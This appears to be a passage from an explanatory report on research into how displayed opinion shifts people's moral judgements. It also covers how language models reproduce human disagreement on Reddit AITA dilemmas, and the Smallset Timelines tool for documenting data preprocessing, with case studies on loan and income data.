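When participants saw both signals, a ten-point rise in like-minded certainty was still associated with about 15% lower odds of weakening (95% confidence interval 7% to 23% lower). Opposing certainty showed no clear effect. The estimate was 5% higher odds of weakening, but the interval ran from 5% lower to about 15% higher, so a sizeable effect remains possible. Neither side's certainty clearly predicted strengthening in this condition.

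Chen and colleagues suggested that the confidence of like-minded people might help a minority resist pressure from the majority, but the direct comparison gives this little support. In the combined condition, 18.1% of minority judgments weakened when the participant's own side was at least as certain as the other, and 20.3% weakened when it was less certain, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was a clear difference among majority judgments, with 4.0% weakening in the first case and 11.7% in the second. The confidence of like-minded people may therefore do more to reassure those already in the majority.

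The researchers wrote that their results show that people update their judgments, but leave open whether the new judgments are more accurate or better justified. Everyday dilemmas rarely have an answer that anyone can check. Learning that many people disagree can be a good reason to think again, and some participants said the exercise had made them reflect. But a confident crowd can be wrong, and support from like-minded people can keep someone from revising a bad judgment as easily as a good one.

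Losing confidence does seem reasonable in some cases. Someone who felt certain about a dilemma and then learns that people split evenly has evidence that it is harder than it seemed. But this depends on whose verdicts they are. Some participants rejected Reddit as an unrepresentative source of opinion, and that objection is stronger here because a display of prejudiced verdicts could look exactly like a display of thoughtful ones.

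### Building AI on human verdicts

Developers who train AI systems on human moral judgments often reduce each AITA thread to a single label, taken from the majority verdict or the top comment. This discards the disagreement that the ANU group set out to measure. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) kept that disagreement in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* and tested whether language models reproduce it.

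The researchers used 1,618 dilemmas that people had posted on AITA in the second half of 2024. A language model rewrote each one, because the models under test had probably seen AITA threads in training. The researchers then asked ten models for a judgment and a reason, once for each human judgment of the dilemma. They compared how often people and models found an action acceptable, so 60% for people and 90% for a model made a gap of 30 percentage points. The average gap was about 25 points for the best family of single models and 22 for a panel that combined all ten.

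The models' judgments came close to people's when people largely agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap between the panel and people rose to about 30 points, and even the best models often kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable". The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The ten values they cited most often made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common human values. Newer models have replaced all ten models tested, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

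The test does not settle whether a model should reproduce the human split. The models had instructions to act as impartial evaluators and decide whether the behaviour was acceptable. An evaluator that gives the same answer every time scores poorly on a divided dilemma, even if it could correctly report that people disagree. A poor score therefore does not show that a model misunderstood human opinion. But the results do suggest that someone who asks once about a dilemma that divides people evenly may get one firm answer and no hint that half of them would reject it.

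Russo and colleagues cut the average gap from 22 points to 8 by giving the model a set of values that people tend to cite on the topic, sampled afresh for each answer. They took the values from human comments in the same dataset, so the improvement might be smaller on new dilemmas. They also noted that most users see only one reply, and suggested that a single answer could set out several moral perspectives.

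A chatbot that reports how people split would show its users something very close to the controversy display in the ANU experiment, so some would probably change their minds without hearing a reason. Chen and colleagues recommended that AI systems summarising human judgments should report both how people divide and how certain each side is, without treating popularity or confidence as evidence that a judgment is right. Such a system should arguably report people's reasons as well. AITA's commenters supplied plenty of the deliberation that Lazar counted as part of democracy, but a tally of verdicts leaves it out.

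## Making data preparation visible

The remaining project from Xie's Texas talk concerns data preprocessing, the cleaning, filtering and recoding that people do before they analyse a dataset or train a model on it. For example, Xie's group dropped AITA posts with fewer than ten comments. If values enter AI through the data people select, as HMI argued, many of them enter during preprocessing, and the code is often the only record of how.

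### One dataset, two answers

*Visualisation and Software to Communicate Data Preprocessing Decisions* (Lucchesi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Xie supervised, gives an example based on real home loan applications in Philadelphia County in 2019. Two imaginary researchers, Alice and Bob, want to compare how often lenders rejected Hispanic White and non-Hispanic White applicants. Alice drops applicants whose race or ethnicity is not recorded. Bob instead fills each gap with the most common value, counting Hispanic applicants of unknown race as White and White applicants of unknown ethnicity as non-Hispanic.

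Alice finds that lenders rejected 9.97% of Hispanic White applicants and 5.52% of other White applicants, a gap of about 4.5 percentage points. Bob gets 12.16% and 5.55%, a gap of 6.6 points. Nearly all the difference between their results comes from 144 Hispanic applicants with no recorded race, 22.22% of whom were unsuccessful. Both choices are risky, because Alice excludes a group with an unusually high rejection rate, while Bob assumes that everyone in it was White, although 18% of Hispanic applicants in the data were not.

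If Alice and Bob each trained a model to predict loan decisions, the models would learn from different applicants and could make different predictions. Someone with only the finished model could not tell which data preparation choice had been made. Publishing the code would help, but many people can't read code, and those who can may struggle with somebody else's script.

### How a Smallset Timeline works

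Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022), in *Smallset Timelines*, proposed a figure that shows these choices and is compact enough to print in a paper. A Smallset is a handful of rows from the dataset, usually 5 to 15. The Timeline is a series of pictures of those rows at successive stages of preprocessing. A free software package, smallsets, draws the figure from a script written in R or Python, two common languages for data analysis. In its current version, the process has five steps:

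1. The analyst adds a comment to the script for each snapshot. The comment names the dataset and contains a caption, which explains what the code does and ideally why.
2. The software picks the rows.
3. It runs the script on the whole dataset and copies the chosen rows at each snapshot point.
4. It compares each snapshot with the next and colours the cells to distinguish data that the script added, deleted, edited or left alone.
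5. It lays out the snapshots in order, with their captions.

The example on the smallsets website has three snapshots. In the first, the script removes rows with FALSE in one column. It then fills the gaps in two columns with each column's mean, and drops another column because too many values are missing. Finally, it adds a column summing two others.

An early version of the software could run the script on the chosen rows alone. This was potentially faster, but Lucchesi removed the option because it could show misleading results. For example, the mean of five rows is rarely the mean of the whole dataset. The analyst still controls the level of detail. If a cell changes twice between snapshots, only the later change is visible.

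### Choosing the rows

An analyst who picked the rows by hand could leave out awkward ones. Random selection prevents this but may miss rare changes. When Lucchesi and colleagues drew five rows at random from a 100-row test dataset, they got no example of the first preprocessing step.

They therefore turned the choice into an optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be 1 if the software selects row i and 0 if it doesn't, let K be the number of rows wanted, and let cᵢₕ be 1 if step h changes row i and 0 otherwise. The selection must satisfy two constraints:

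Σᵢ zᵢ = K

Σᵢ zᵢcᵢₕ > 0 for every step h

The first fixes the number of rows, and the second ensures that every step has at least one example. The simpler method, "coverage", accepts any selection that meets both. The other method also looks for variety, by maximising:

Σᵢ Σₗ zᵢ zₗ qᵢₗ

Here qᵢₗ is the number of columns in which rows i and l have different labels, and a cell's label records the last thing that happened to it.

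Suppose a lender has a table of six applicants and wants to show three of them. The script deletes applicants under 18 (step 1), fills in missing incomes with the mean (step 2), and adds a column for the ratio of loan to income (step 3). The labels are U for unchanged, E for edited, A for added and D for deleted.

| Row | Age | Income | Loan | Ratio | Steps that change the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
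| 1 | U | U | U | A | 3 |
| 2 | U | E | U | A | 2, 3 |
| 3 | D | D | D | D | 1 |
| 4 | U | U | U | A | 3 |
| 5 | U | E | U | A | 2, 3 |
| 6 | D | D | D | D | 1 |

There are 20 ways to choose three rows. To give coverage, a selection must include row 3 or 6, which show a deletion, and row 2 or 5, which show a filled-in income and the new column. Twelve of the 20 selections meet both requirements, so a random draw would fail 40% of the time.

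Rows 2, 3 and 5 satisfy coverage, but rows 2 and 5 look identical. Their distance is 0, and each differs from row 3 in all four columns, for a total of 8. Swapping row 5 for row 1 raises the total to 9, because rows 1 and 2 differ in one column. No selection scores higher, so the variety method picks one row of each kind. (The formula counts every pair twice, which doubles the totals but leaves the ranking unchanged.)

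smallsets picks rows at random unless the analyst asks for one of these methods, so a Timeline made with the default settings may miss a step. Both methods need Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that is free for academics. The variety method is slow on large datasets because it compares every pair of rows. For the 374,943 Californian records in one of the case studies below, it would have to calculate about 140 billion distances.

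Neither method is designed to show how common a change is. A step that deletes one row in a million can look the same as a step that deletes half the dataset, unless the caption gives the numbers.

### Software defects and incomes

The first case study used data that NASA released in the early 2000s for research on predicting which pieces of software contain bugs. Lucchesi and colleagues drew Timelines for one dataset, CM1, which has 505 rows and 41 columns. Following another team's recommendations, they removed three columns that never vary, replaced 161 missing values with zeros, and deleted 49 duplicate rows and two inconsistent ones. Some researchers had dropped rows with missing values instead, which would remove almost a third of CM1. Others had left duplicates in, so a model could be tested on rows it had been trained on.

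Lucchesi and colleagues trained no models on CM1, so their case study does not measure any effect on predictions. In the thesis, Lucchesi cites better evidence from Ghotra and colleagues, who in 2015 revisited a finding that different prediction methods performed about equally well on NASA's data. They first reproduced the finding, then removed every row that failed any of 18 checks for implausible values. This removed between 12.9% and 87.1% of each dataset's rows. On the remaining data, the methods performed notably differently.

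The second case study did measure effects on predictions. Lucchesi and colleagues took 2015 data from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, for California, Connecticut and Utah. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold, and compared four ways of preparing the data:

| Setting | People included | Threshold in California |
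|---|---|---|
| Default-50K | Over 16, earning more than $100 and usually working at least an hour a week | $50,000 |
| Default-median | As above | $36,000, the median for this group |
| Validity-match | Everyone over 16, including people with no work or a negative income | $36,000 |
| Validity-median | As above | $22,500, the median for this group |

The work and income filters cut the Californian data from 299,619 people to 187,475, and 58% of those removed were women. In the narrower group, 43.8% of women had incomes above a threshold of $36,000, compared with 29.4% in the wider group. Excluding people without paid work makes women's incomes appear much closer to men's.

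The researchers then compared the model's predictions for men and women on two measures of fairness. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that the model predicts will be above the threshold. Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who actually are above it.

The gap in statistical parity varied significantly between settings in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah. The gap in equality of opportunity was significantly different in Utah's $50,000 setting than in the other three. It also differed between some settings in California, but varied much less in Connecticut. The researchers charted these gaps without listing their sizes.

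Data preparation can therefore change the result of a fairness test, though it doesn't always. A smaller gap under one setting doesn't necessarily mean a fairer model, because changing the threshold or the population also changes the prediction task. That is a good reason to report both the threshold and the population. Two studies could use the same survey and threshold and still not be comparable.

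### Contributors and companion documents

Lydia Lucchesi was a doctoral student in Xie's lab. Her co-authors were Xie; Petra Kuhnert of Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency; and the sociologist Jenny Davis. The software manual, *Package {smallsets}* (2023), lists Lucchesi as the author and the other three as thesis supervisors.

The paper draws on Davis's work on "affordances", the ways in which a tool's features shape what people do with it. The captions, for example, are meant to encourage reflexivity, a practice from qualitative social research of examining how one's own assumptions affect one's work. Lucchesi thanked Kuhnert for many conversations about R. Optimisation is one of Xie's research interests, so she may have helped with the row-selection problem, but the paper does not say who devised it.

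HMI's role in this work is clearer than in the attention research. Lucchesi's thesis acknowledges funding from HMI and feedback from its students, and the 2022 paper acknowledges comments from the HMI team.

The researchers designed Timelines to accompany broader documentation, such as datasheets and model cards. A datasheet contains answers to standard questions about how a dataset was created and how it should be used. A model card is a short description of a trained model's purpose and performance. Four of the 57 questions in the datasheet template concern preprocessing, including question 33, which is whether any was done. An analyst could reply "yes, we removed incomplete records", which would give readers little information about the people whose records were removed, whereas a Timeline could show examples.

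Lucchesi and colleagues also suggested putting a Timeline in the part of a model card that describes the evaluation data. In the talk that UT Austin announced, Xie presented the tool as a possible "plug-in" to both datasheets and model cards. The model card is probably the better place for people who have only the finished model, since they may never see the datasheet. They would also need a Timeline for the training data, because Alice's and Bob's choices would have shaped the model through that data.

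### What a Timeline can miss

A Timeline records each choice but doesn't show whether it was sound or how much it matters. Bob's guesses about race appear in the same colour as correcting an obvious typing error would. To find out how much a choice matters, an analyst has to prepare the data in several reasonable ways and compare the results, a method that Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016 as "multiverse analysis".

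The figure also depends heavily on its captions, as Lucchesi's own Timeline for Alice shows. Its captions mention that Alice dropped 138 applicants with no recorded ethnicity, who barely affect the result, but omit the 144 with no recorded race. Alice dropped those 144 when she restricted the data to White applicants, and they account for almost all of her disagreement with Bob. The last caption also gives the number of remaining applicants as 6,157, which is Bob's total. By the thesis's counts, Alice should have 5,875. The software prints captions as the analyst wrote them, so it does not catch such errors.

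Privacy is another difficulty. By default, smallsets leaves the cells blank, but Lucchesi warned that an unusual combination of changes could still identify someone. The coverage rule can add to the risk, because if a step changes only one person's record, that record has to appear in the figure.

The software also handles joins between datasets badly. In R, it tracks each row by its name, but R's standard command for merging two tables renames the rows. If a table's rows are named 1, 3, 4 and 5, they may become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the software would then track the old row 4 as row 3. Lucchesi considered adding an identification column, but a script that sums across columns could include it by mistake, and she left the problem open. This is a serious limitation because many projects combine data from several sources.

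Smallset Timelines also work only for tables. In *Smallset Timelines*, a November 2024 post on the lab's website, Xie and Lucchesi confirmed that the software did not yet support large language models or preprocessing spread over several scripts. It therefore can't document how a developer filtered the text used to train a chatbot.

### Testing and uptake

Lucchesi released the software in November 2022 and revised it substantially in February and December 2023. In August 2026, the package's page in R's main public library (Lucchesi, *smallsets*, 2023) still listed the December version, 2.0.0, as the latest.

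The only formal evaluation of smallsets so far appears to be in Lucchesi's thesis. In August 2023 she held four online focus groups with 13 data practitioners from her professional network. They watched a short presentation of the software, which two of them had already tried. Many liked the visual approach, and several expected that adding the comments would improve the documentation in their code. These responses are encouraging, but people who know a tool's creator may be kinder about it than strangers, and most were reacting to a demonstration.

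The discussions also suggested why analysts might not bother. One participant said that nobody had ever asked about their preprocessing code. Another was writing a paper that left preprocessing out because the team assumed it would not affect the results.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people understand preprocessing better from a Timeline than from a written description, or whether making a Timeline leads analysts to change their decisions. *Understanding the Effects of Increased Transparency on Data Preprocessing Through In-Process Visualizations* (Su, 2025) reports a user study of a different tool, the Preprocess Analyzer.

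There is little evidence of uptake. In August 2026, R Observatory's *Lydia R. Lucchesi* showed 351 downloads of smallsets over the previous 30 days and about 2,800 over the previous year. Downloads can include automated copies and do not show how many people made a Timeline. In January 2025, R Package Scholar's *smallsets* listed no other R packages that build on it, though this matters less for a tool that analysts use directly. There is no public sign that a company, government agency or journal has made Smallset Timelines part of its standard documentation.
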